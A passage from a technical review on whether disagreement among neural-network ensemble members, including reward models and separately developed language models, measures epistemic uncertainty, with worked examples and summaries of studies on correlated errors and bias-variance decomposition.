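Several things could produce this trend without greater uncertainty about human preferences. All three sizes used the same learning rate on these tasks, which may suit some sizes better than others. The best candidates can also have almost equal scores, so a small difference between two reward models can change which candidate ranks first. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a general rule.

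Unstable fine-tuning can also make models disagree. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. Across runs, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger, which has about three times as many parameters. The paper attributes the difference to unstable training. Models with very different error rates must disagree on some examples, but this kind of disagreement is little help in identifying which predictions the training data leave uncertain.

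Gleave and Irving compared models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters and found that disagreement tracked error slightly better in the larger models. They did not report how the amount of disagreement changed with model size.

These results are compatible with the finding that language models pretrained from different seeds agree more about the next token as they grow. Fine-tuned reward models learn a different task from far less data, and a larger model may have more ways to fit that data. But the largest reward models compared had 3 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for adapter ensembles or for base models of the size developers now use.

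## Do separately developed language models make different mistakes?

Language models from different developers make partly different mistakes, but they share far more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. This happens more often with more accurate models.

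Models from different companies differ in design, training data and training methods as well as in seed, so a shared checkpoint cannot explain why they agree. A group of them is not a deep ensemble, whose members differ only in seed. Their disagreement also comes from other sources, such as data variance, so one would expect them to disagree more than the members of a deep ensemble do. They are not fully separate, though, because developers use much of the same public text and sometimes train on the output of each other's models.

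### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two models each answer 95% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the questions, so they agree at least 90% of the time even though their errors are unrelated. The table compares them with two weaker models.

| | Both models 60% accurate | Both models 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 90.25% |
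| Both wrong | 16% | 0.25% |
| Raw agreement if they choose wrong answers at random | 41.3% | 90.33% |
| Raw agreement if they always choose the same wrong answer | 52% | 90.50% |

For the accurate pair, raw agreement hardly changes between the last two rows, but agreement when both models are wrong rises from 33%, which is chance level, to 100%. Agreement when both are wrong is therefore the informative measure. Estimating it requires a long test, because this pair is wrong together on only 25 questions in 10,000.

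Models can also fail on the same questions but give different wrong answers. That disagreement can warn a user, who would get no warning if the wrong answers were the same.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement on wrong answers using two public leaderboards.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
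| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Chance agreement is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22% of the test's questions wrong, and they gave the same answer to 99.87% of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models, but agreement that close suggests a common origin.

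Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also counts failures on the same questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that independent models would agree if they gave the correct option the same average probability and spread the rest evenly across the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means the two models agree no more than independent models would.

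They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two collections of hard questions, and it did so in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, one of the two collections. It also rose when they used only each model's top answer. A different measure of the models' full probability distributions stayed flat. Weak models may look alike on that measure because they spread their probability widely, which would hide a rise in shared mistakes.

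### Size, accuracy and training data

Kim, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression to all pairs of HuggingFace models and found that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers. Model size was almost unrelated to this agreement once accuracy was taken into account. Each row of the table gives the change in agreement when the other characteristics are held fixed.

| Characteristic of the pair | Change in agreement when both are wrong (percentage points) |
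|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 |
| Both one standard deviation larger than average | +0.3 |

Growth can still make models agree more by making them more accurate. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the regression predicts 60% agreement between two models from different companies if both have average accuracy, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

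Training data may matter more than design. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter model that is not a Transformer, with Transformers of similar size and accuracy. They tested both base models, which have only been pretrained, and versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Pair | Similarity of base models | Similarity of instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
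| Falcon Mamba and Falcon Transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon Transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Instruction tuning increased similarity in every comparison, and Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. Greater confidence could also explain part of the increase, since two identical models score 1 only if they put all their probability on one answer to each question.

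### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that better models may choose these more often. If two models both rule out the same one of three wrong options, their chance of agreeing when both are wrong rises from one third to one half. If they both rule out the same two, they always agree when both are wrong. The rate of agreement expected by chance may therefore rise with accuracy.

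Errors in the answer key could have an even larger effect. Suppose the key is wrong for 1% of four-option questions, and two models make independent errors and choose wrong answers at random. If each model is really right 60% of the time, the two give the same answer on 34% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. This rises to 38% if each is right 75% of the time and 81% if each is right 95% of the time. At 95%, most of these apparent shared mistakes are questions that both models answered correctly.

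Faulty answer keys could therefore produce much of the rise in agreement among very accurate models, but they are unlikely to explain all the agreement. On Helm, the regression still predicts 52% agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation below average accuracy.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained their result. Similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, and slightly higher on the hardest. But they averaged over the accuracy groups, so this check does not directly show that the trend with accuracy holds among equally difficult questions.

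Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error as its score minus a human rating. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Any mistake in the human rating enters both models' errors, so this figure has the same shared-baseline problem as the earlier comparison between ensembles and wide networks.

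### When every model fails

Figures for pairs of models do not determine how well a larger group will do. In this example, two groups of three models answer four true-or-false questions.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions model A gets wrong | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Questions model B gets wrong | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Questions model C gets wrong | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | one | one |
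| Questions all three get wrong | one | none |
| Questions a majority vote gets right | three | one |

Every model has the same accuracy and every pair of models has the same error correlation, but the vote is right three times as often in the first group. For every question, at least one model in the second group is right, so a system that always picked a correct model would answer every question correctly.

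Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the error correlations between all pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, since a program graded the answers by matching and even the best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for models this strong.

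The format of a question also affects whether models all fail on it together. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when the models could choose from a list of options, but all of them failed on ten when they had to write an answer. Multiple choice can hide the fact that no model knows the answer, because some will probably guess it. If 52 models guessed independently on a four-option question, the chance that all of them would miss it is less than one in a million.

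Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### Combining models of unequal quality

A mixed ensemble may give poor results because its members differ in accuracy, not because they make the same mistakes. If three models make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote on true-or-false questions is right 89.6% of the time. If their accuracies are instead 90%, 80% and 70%, the vote is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the best member alone. Separately developed models often differ in accuracy, while members of a deep ensemble are usually about equally good.

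This helps explain the results of *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), an audit of 30 models. In every group of two to four models, at least one model correctly answered a question that the group's best model got wrong. But the group's vote beat its best model in only 10% of the 4,060 groups of three, or 19% when the best model was chosen using separate questions.

Groups that disagreed more gained less from voting (rank correlation −0.67). Weak models disagree more, so disagreement partly reflected low accuracy. At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement (one model right and the other wrong) means fewer shared failures, as in the voting ensembles of Theisen and colleagues. After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of the best and average members, more shared failure was still associated with a smaller gain (correlation −0.43). This association was much weaker on hard questions.

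*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) adjusts for accuracy in a different way. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%. If their errors were independent, the weaker model would be right while the stronger was wrong on 12% of all questions. If the actual figure is 6%, Ali's adjusted correlation is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. Adding the weaker model could then help on that 6% of questions, but it could do harm on the 26% where only the stronger model is right. Among pairs drawn from ten models, ordinary error correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in the gain from combining them. The adjusted version explained 67% on the main science benchmark.

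Diversity helps more clearly when the models are similar in quality. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best of those models. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and its errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

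The measured benefit also depends on the comparison. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026), one language model read candidate answers from others and wrote the final answer. When it saw answers from two different models, its accuracy was 9.3 points higher than when it saw one answer twice, but only 1.0 point higher than when it saw that answer once, and 3.0 points lower than when it solved the questions without any candidates. The last two differences could be due to chance.

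Kim then compared weaker and stronger groups of three models on 200 questions that require several facts.

| Answers shown to the final model | Accuracy with weaker models | Accuracy with stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Three from different models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

Adding the other two answers lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with the weaker models and raised it by 6.7 points with the stronger ones. So combining models doesn't always help less when the models are better. However, the stronger models were also allowed to reason at much greater length before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model strength.

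### Written judgments and fact-checking

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with no single correct answer. Sixteen models from ten families each wrote interpretations of 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. A separate model converted the texts into vectors, and the researchers used the similarities between the vectors to calculate an effective number of different texts. This number is 1 if all 16 texts are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common.

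The average was 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated texts from a single model, a baseline the researchers had not planned. Sixteen texts would score about 1.7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.91, and texts about the same patient in the same prescribed format may easily be that similar, so the low average doesn't mean that the models offered fewer than two clinical opinions. The comparison with 1.43 is more informative and suggests that 15 additional models added little variety. In the four families with a smaller and a larger version, size had no consistent effect on how much a model's texts differed from the rest.

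Using another model family also did not reduce shared errors in fact-checking. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested four models from three families on 300 claims. In their system, two model roles propose quotations as evidence, an auditor judges what each quotation establishes, and ordinary code derives a verdict or abstains. Replacing the auditor with a model from another family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a separate judge's verdicts. With each auditor, between 77% and 81% of the verdicts were correct.

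All the roles read the same evidence, so a misleading passage could mislead models from every family, much as shared preference data misled separately pretrained reward models. The judge with 27 billion parameters was right on fewer claims than the one with 9 billion (156 versus 186), mainly because it declined to decide more often.

### Similar features, different answers

Researchers sometimes take similarities in language models' internal features as evidence that the models are converging. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that such similarities poorly predict whether models give the same answers. They studied 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. Their main measure of similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

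Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before it became possible to detect whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. It was slightly higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which means much of the similarity cannot come from what the models have learned. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode questions in similar ways but differ in how they reach answers. They did not measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer, so their results do not contradict the agreement found on the leaderboards.

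## Does low disagreement mean that little epistemic uncertainty remains?

Low disagreement alone does not show that little epistemic uncertainty remains, because it means only that another seed would have led to nearly the same prediction. Members can agree because the data determine the answer, but also because they all make the same error, or because their predictions would all change in the same way if they had different training data.

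The low disagreement of large networks can be read in three ways. The optimistic reading is that they have learned what small networks had not, so little epistemic uncertainty remains. The second is that the uncertainty remains, but varying the random seed no longer exposes it. The most sceptical is that variance across seeds never measured epistemic uncertainty well in overparameterized networks, which have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. The evidence favors the sceptical reading for the amount of uncertainty, although disagreement is often still useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty.

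### The same disagreement with very different errors

As explained at the start, the members' disagreement includes neither data variance nor bias. In the invented example below, the labels have no noise, and two sets of large networks disagree equally little.

| | Small networks | Large networks, uncertainty remains | Large networks, uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
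| Data variance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| Seed variance (disagreement) | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected squared error | 0.12 | 0.051 | 0.0024 |
| Disagreement as a share of error | 42% | 2% | 42% |

In the middle column, the error falls about 2.4-fold while disagreement falls 50-fold. In the last column, both fall 50-fold, so a user who sees only the disagreement cannot tell which kind of network they have.

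More examples would reduce the data variance of 0.03, so it is epistemic by the usual definition. Bias is harder to classify. If it comes from regularization that suits a small data set, more data would allow weaker regularization and less bias, but more data would not help if the model's design cannot represent the right answer.

Even in the small networks, disagreement accounts for only 42% of the error. If that share were constant, a user could measure it once on labeled data and scale the disagreement up. But the share varies, so a correction that worked for the small networks would fail badly for those in the middle column.

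### When disagreement matches test error

An experiment with pairs of image classifiers gives the best evidence that low disagreement means little epistemic uncertainty remains. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) compared how often two networks gave a test image different labels with the error rate of a single network. Two networks that each have an error rate of 10% could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of images. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. The table gives the results for ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

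| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Disagreement also tracked the small changes in error from varying width, depth and batch size. If disagreement matched error at every scale, a 50-fold fall in disagreement would mean a 50-fold fall in error, as in the last column of the invented example.

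Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the members' votes are calibrated. Suppose that on each of 1,000 images, 80% of members vote "cat" and 20% vote "dog". If the votes are calibrated, 800 of the images show cats.

1. A randomly chosen network calls 20% of the 800 cats dogs and 80% of the 200 dogs cats. That makes 160 + 160 = 320 errors.
2. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so they disagree on 320 images.
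3. For any other share of votes q, both rates are 2q(1 − q). They match in every such group of images, and therefore overall.

When calibration is imperfect, the two rates differ by at most the calibration error, summed over classes. For the networks that differed in their starting weights, the difference was 3.0 percentage points and the limit was 9.8. Perfect calibration makes the two rates equal, but they can also be equal without it. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four data points in which agreement equals accuracy even though one of the classifiers is badly calibrated.

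When disagreement matches error, the disagreement-error ratio used by Theisen and colleagues is 1. The ratio was below 1 for their wide image classifiers and only about 0.43 for the fine-tuned copies of BERT, so disagreement would have understated the BERT copies' error by more than half.

### The objection to the calibration condition

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and those labels could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this but think calibration is a fair assumption for in-distribution data.

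Kirsch and Gal tested the assumption with 25 WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error rose as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. It was also higher overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The assumption therefore fails on difficult and unfamiliar images, where a warning would be most valuable. Jiang and colleagues had found that the match held under some changes of image source, but it failed even for their pretrained networks when the images changed from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs.

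The objection does not undermine all of the optimistic case. On in-distribution images, predictions were better calibrated where members agreed, and low disagreement there is reasonable evidence of low error. Kirsch and Gal also concede that test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which their account of calibration does not explain.

They also point out that the disagreement rate compares labels and ignores probabilities, so it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If an image is ambiguous and the members give "cat" probabilities of 0.49 or 0.51, they choose different labels about half the time, although their predictions are almost identical. The theorem also holds for a single calibrated network if its labels are sampled from its predicted probabilities, so it does not depend on training with different seeds.

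Even with perfect calibration, agreement in probabilities is weaker evidence than agreement in labels that little epistemic uncertainty remains. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* gives the example of a model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text. Two copies of this model would be perfectly calibrated and agree completely, despite having learned nothing from the context.

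### Bias and variance on single images

Averages over a test set can hide large differences between images. In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) estimated squared bias and variance separately for each image, using networks with different starting weights and resampled training sets. Squared bias and variance were nearly equal on images that the networks classified correctly. A straight line on logarithmic scales explained at least 97.7% of the variation in four combinations of network and data set. The relationship was clearer in larger networks.

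This supports the optimistic reading, because it means that variance does not disappear on an image while the bias stays large. Calibration explains much of it. The squared bias here is the distance between the average prediction and the label, and for a calibrated ensemble it equals, on average,

variance + the members' average quadratic uncertainty.

The last term is close to zero when each member's prediction is nearly certain, as is usual for large classifiers. When the members' individual predictions are uncertain, the variance understates the bias.

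Chen and colleagues found that squared bias exceeded variance on misclassified images. With two classes, this is unavoidable. If the members give the true class an average probability m, the squared bias is 2(1 − m)² and the variance is at most 2m(1 − m), which is smaller whenever m is below one half. Disagreement must therefore understate the error on the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong. The variance they measured also includes the effect of resampling, so their result does not carry over directly to an ensemble that varies only the seed.

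### Uncertainty that the members share

*Position* illustrates how bias can leave epistemic uncertainty that disagreement does not measure. Its example is an ensemble that predicts both a value and the amount of noise around it. In one part of the input range, there was almost no noise but the function was hard to learn, and regularization kept every member from fitting it. The ensemble's estimates there were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, although the reverse was true.

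Suppose the true value is 0.8, the noise variance is 0.01 and every member predicts 0.5. The squared differences between predictions and training labels then average 0.3² + 0.01 = 0.10. Each member learns 0.10 as the noise variance, and the ensemble reports zero epistemic uncertainty. This can happen only if the members don't fit their training labels exactly. Networks that do would underestimate the noise.

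*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts part of this criticism and proves that if a model's spread is properly calibrated, that spread cannot also encode bias. It argues that such a model can still be trusted locally, and rejects the broader claim that bias makes epistemic uncertainty impossible to estimate.

Agreement can also be the correct result of training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a task with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data come from input 0, where labels are coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit. Examples from input 0 provide no information about the bit, no matter how many there are, but a single example from input 1 reveals it.

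Young then considers networks trained on many versions of such a task, each with a new hidden bit. The best prediction at input 1 is 50% for each label, so every well-trained network converges to it. In a version where the label matches the bit 90% of the time, knowing the bit would remove 0.368 nats of uncertainty about the label (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The mutual information among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, even though the hidden bit was still just as uncertain.

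This result concerns longer training and doesn't directly cover larger networks. It also applies more to systems that learn across many tasks, including models that pick up a task from examples in their input, than to an ordinary ensemble trained once on one data set. For an ordinary ensemble, the random-feature formula already gives an example in which disagreement vanishes as width grows while the Bayesian variance stays the same. Similarly, Kirsch's group averages agreed more and more while the networks inside each group kept disagreeing.

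A network's design can also cause low disagreement, even when the network is not very large. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies networks that combine each item's features with those of its neighbors, the items linked to it. Ensemble members trained from different seeds had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they disagreed very little even in standard designs. A toy experiment on a chain of 100 linked items suggests that the smoothing caused by combining neighbors' features limits disagreement.

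### Language models lose the signal more slowly than the error

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* reports that as members grow, the error they share falls faster than their disagreement. We would expect the opposite if ensembles stopped measuring uncertainty as their members grew. The paper divides reducible loss into a *visible* part, which averaging removes, and an *invisible* part, which remains in the ensemble. In the Delphi models, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters lower the visible part by 37% and the invisible part by 53%.

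These models therefore do not follow the middle column of the invented example. But by the figures given earlier, seed disagreement accounted for only about 8% to 14% of reducible loss in the Pythia and Delphi models at every tested size. That makes it a poor measure of how much reducible loss remains, even if the share it captures is rising. This fits the sceptical reading better than the idea that disagreement was once a good measure and later failed.

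The invisible part is not all epistemic, because some of it would shrink only with a larger model, not with more data. The rise in the visible share again depends on the estimate of irreducible loss.

### When the starting weights set the amount

The sceptical reading has its clearest support in a linear model that one can solve exactly. Young considers models with more weights than training examples, noiseless labels and training by gradient descent. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples touch. In all other directions each member keeps its random start. Hence

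disagreement at x = α² u(x),

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and u(x) is the squared length of the part of x that lies in the untouched directions. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance is τ² u(x).

With 60 weights and 20 examples, training leaves 40 of the 60 directions unchanged, so u averages 0.67 for an input of length 1. Let τ be 1. An ensemble that starts with α = 1 then has the correct variance, 0.67. The variance falls to 0.0067 with α = 0.1 and to 0 with α = 0. The average prediction and its expected squared error of 0.67 are the same in all three cases, so a training setting can change disagreement a hundredfold without changing how much epistemic uncertainty remains.

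Young's ensembles of 256 such models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Networks that learn features are not linear models, but very wide networks in the NTK limit depend on their starting function in the same way. The random-feature models described earlier support the same conclusion, since their disagreement measures the effect of extra width.

The weights can also remain uncertain when the function they compute is known, because many weight settings can compute the same function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) examines these equivalent settings. It predicts that ordinary ensembles and ensembles that also sample weights around each member will report similar predictive uncertainty when the network can represent the true function. The extra sampling should help more when there are few training examples.

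### How much uncertainty, and where

The linear model also provides the best argument for using disagreement. The ratio of disagreement to Bayesian variance is α²/τ² at every input, so an ensemble with the wrong α gives the wrong amount of uncertainty everywhere but still ranks the inputs correctly. A correct ranking is enough to select the most uncertain 5% of cases to send to a person.

Several results suggest that in real networks, the ranking of inputs by disagreement can persist even as the amount of disagreement shrinks. As Kirsch's MNIST networks got wider, they disagreed less, but their disagreement separated images of clothing from digits slightly better. The close relationship between bias and variance on correctly classified images also concerns the ranking of images more than the amount of variance.

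*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* estimated the reducible loss at each point in a text by comparing predictions with those of a larger reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the smaller Qwen models. Among the larger public models, disagreement ranked these points by reducible loss better than a single model's entropy or a simple predictor trained on a model's internal features. Entropy is probably a weak guide here because much of the uncertainty about the next word is aleatoric. The reference models come from the same or similar families as the smaller models, so they may share errors that this test cannot detect.

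In other cases, disagreement is lower where epistemic uncertainty should be higher. The ensemble in *Position* disagreed least where its bias was greatest, and the large networks of Fellaji and Pennerath disagreed less about unfamiliar images of house numbers than about familiar images. Abe and colleagues' conditional test raises a different doubt, because disagreement added little information beyond the members' average uncertainty.

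Disagreement between ensemble members can shrink without becoming noisier. With five members, the relative error in an estimate of variance does not depend on how large the variance is. But counting label differences gives most inputs a score of zero when the five members almost always choose the same label. Disagreement in ensembles of large models should therefore be measured by comparing the members' probabilities. Even a perfect ranking of inputs by uncertainty is not enough to decide whether to stop collecting data, because that depends on how much uncertainty is left.

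### Tests that could separate the explanations

Three experiments could distinguish the readings if researchers repeated them with networks of different sizes.

| Test | Uncertainty is resolved | Ensembles stopped measuring it | Seed variance never measured it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate where members are unanimous | Close to the rate of faulty or ambiguous labels | Unanimous errors become a larger share of all errors with size | Many unanimous errors at every size |
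| Retraining on new or resampled data | Predictions barely move | Predictions move much more than across seeds, but only in large networks | Movement and seed variance match poorly at every size |
| Adding data where members agreed | Predictions barely move | Predictions move in large networks only | Predictions move at every size |

The unanimity test is the easiest to run. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a suitable measure called *average wrong agreement*, which is the share of all comparisons between two members in which both give the same wrong label. The counts given earlier for the fine-tuned BERT copies provide a rough result for one model size. At most 7.5% of the copies' unanimous answers were wrong, which is less than half their average error rate but far from zero. Some of those examples may be mislabeled.

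Researchers have run the test more often on groups of different language models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 problems. Two of these were grading errors, which leaves four, or 2% of the total. In one of the four, all the models calculated 2,500 revolutions for a particle accelerator where the answer key had 3,536. In another, they gave the right quantity in different units. True shared misconceptions may therefore be rarer than 2%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different developers, one from OpenAI and several from Anthropic, also tended to be confident when they shared a wrong answer.

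*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows when agreement guarantees a correct answer. If no single wrong answer receives more than 1/L of all the wrong votes, then any answer with more than 1/L of the total vote must be correct. If the wrong votes are split evenly among three answers, L is 3 and 34% agreement is enough. If they all go to one answer, L is 1 and even a nearly unanimous answer could be wrong. On questions where the leading answer was wrong, the median estimate of L was between 1.33 and 1.50 for the models tested, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75%. A user cannot know L for a new question, and half of these questions had an L below the median, so they would need a higher threshold.

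Unanimous errors can come from ambiguous labels as well as from epistemic uncertainty. If people label an ambiguous picture "cat" 60% of the time, every member of a perfect ensemble answers "cat" and is wrong 40% of the time. The test therefore needs clean labels or several labels for each input.

### What retraining on different data reveals

The pairs of networks that Jiang and colleagues trained provide a simple resampling test. Networks with different starting weights and different training images disagreed on 34.8% of test images, and networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7%. If each label is written as a one-hot vector, the disagreement rate equals the variance of the votes, summed over classes. Seed variance was therefore at least 88% of the total, and data variance at most 12%.

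Changing only the training images produced as much disagreement as changing everything, but that disagreement doesn't reflect data variance alone, because new images also change the course of training, much as a new seed does. Isolating data variance requires averaging over several seeds for each training set.

*Position* separated the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from the training data from the part that comes from the random seed. It did this on a toy problem, with 20 training sets and 10 seeds for each. An ordinary ensemble of 10 matched the seed part but missed the data part. Jain and Bates's reweighting experiments follow the same design and require B + B² networks, or 110 if B is 10. In their experiments, the data part was smaller than the seed part. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives this division between data and seeds as a special case of a more general framework.

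The results of Jiang and colleagues and of Jain and Bates favor ensembles at the sizes tested. None of these comparisons shows how data variance changes as networks grow, which is the difference between the middle and last columns of the invented example. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which total variance, including data variance, rose with network size and then fell once networks could fit their training data. At least some of the data variance may therefore fall along with seed variance. Resampling also cannot detect bias, because every new training set leads to the same systematic error.

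### Adding data where members agree

The remaining test asks directly whether agreement means that there is nothing left to learn:

1. Choose inputs on which the members agree, and record their average prediction.
2. Add labeled examples of the same kind and retrain with several seeds.
3. Compare the change in the average prediction with the original seed variance, and with the change after adding equally many examples elsewhere.

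A large change would show that the members shared an uncertainty that did not appear as disagreement. Nobody appears to have published this test for large networks, but Gleave and Irving ran a similar experiment with reward models. Training on the comparisons on which members disagreed most improved the model no more than training on randomly chosen ones, so the comparisons on which they agreed were apparently not much less informative.

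The new examples must be informative about the input being tested. In Young's task with the hidden bit, a million more examples from input 0 would leave the prediction at input 1 unchanged, and the test would wrongly suggest that no uncertainty remained. In another of Young's constructed problems, increasing the number of examples from the usual source from 2 to 32 raised the epistemic uncertainty about a distant input from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

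Young concludes that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual measure. All the uncertainty at input 1 is epistemic when measured by mutual information with the hidden bit, yet no amount of training data of the same kind can reduce it. Young separates uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. A developer cannot tell from a single score for epistemic uncertainty whether to collect more of the same data or data from a different source.

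### Does resampling restore the signal?

The easiest remedy is to train each member on its own resampled data set, so that disagreement includes data variance as well as seed variance. In the invented example, this would raise the reported figure from 0.001 to 0.031 for the large networks whose uncertainty remains, but the figure would still omit the squared bias of 0.02.

The gains have been smaller in practice. Jain and Bates measured a data part at most about half as large as the seed part, and *Position* found that even ensembles trained on resampled data showed less variance than models retrained on fresh data sets.

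Jain and Bates reweight the examples instead of leaving some out, which avoids the harm bagging does to the members. Judging by the linear model, reweighting may stop working in very large networks. If a model fits every label exactly, the weights change how fast training reaches a solution but not which one it reaches. Members with the same start would then make identical predictions, and the estimated data variance would be zero. Real networks are not linear and often stop training earlier, so the effect is probably weaker. Still, when a network fits its data exactly, a low estimate of data variance is not good evidence that a fresh data set would give the same predictions.

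### Do randomized priors restore it?

A *randomized prior function* adds disagreement deliberately. Each member has the form

f(x) = g(x) + α p(x),

where p is a random network that never changes, g is the part that training adjusts, and α sets the strength of the random part. At a training input with label 3 and αp = 2, g learns to output 1. Far from the data, nothing teaches g to cancel p, so the members differ.

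*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that ensembles with randomized prior functions significantly outperformed ensembles without such a mechanism. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) combines these functions with resampling in ensembles of 100 small networks and describes both additions as crucial to the improvement over ordinary ensembles. The related correction by He and colleagues, described earlier, had mixed results on unfamiliar data.

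In the linear model, the remedy can account for bias. If α equals τ, the disagreement at each input equals the expected squared error of the average prediction there, and all of that error is bias. But the user has to choose α, and a tenfold mistake in α changes the reported variance a hundredfold. Without labeled data from the relevant inputs to check it, the amount of disagreement restored is the user's assumption about the problem.

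Randomized priors also work only where training leaves the function undetermined. In Young's example, training across many tasks fixes the prediction at input 1, so g would learn to cancel p there and the members would agree on 50% again. The method would not reveal an error that every member learns from the training data, such as the reward models' shared preference for lists. The networks in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* had two hidden layers of 50 units each, so its results are weak evidence about whether a randomized prior would give a useful signal in a large language model.
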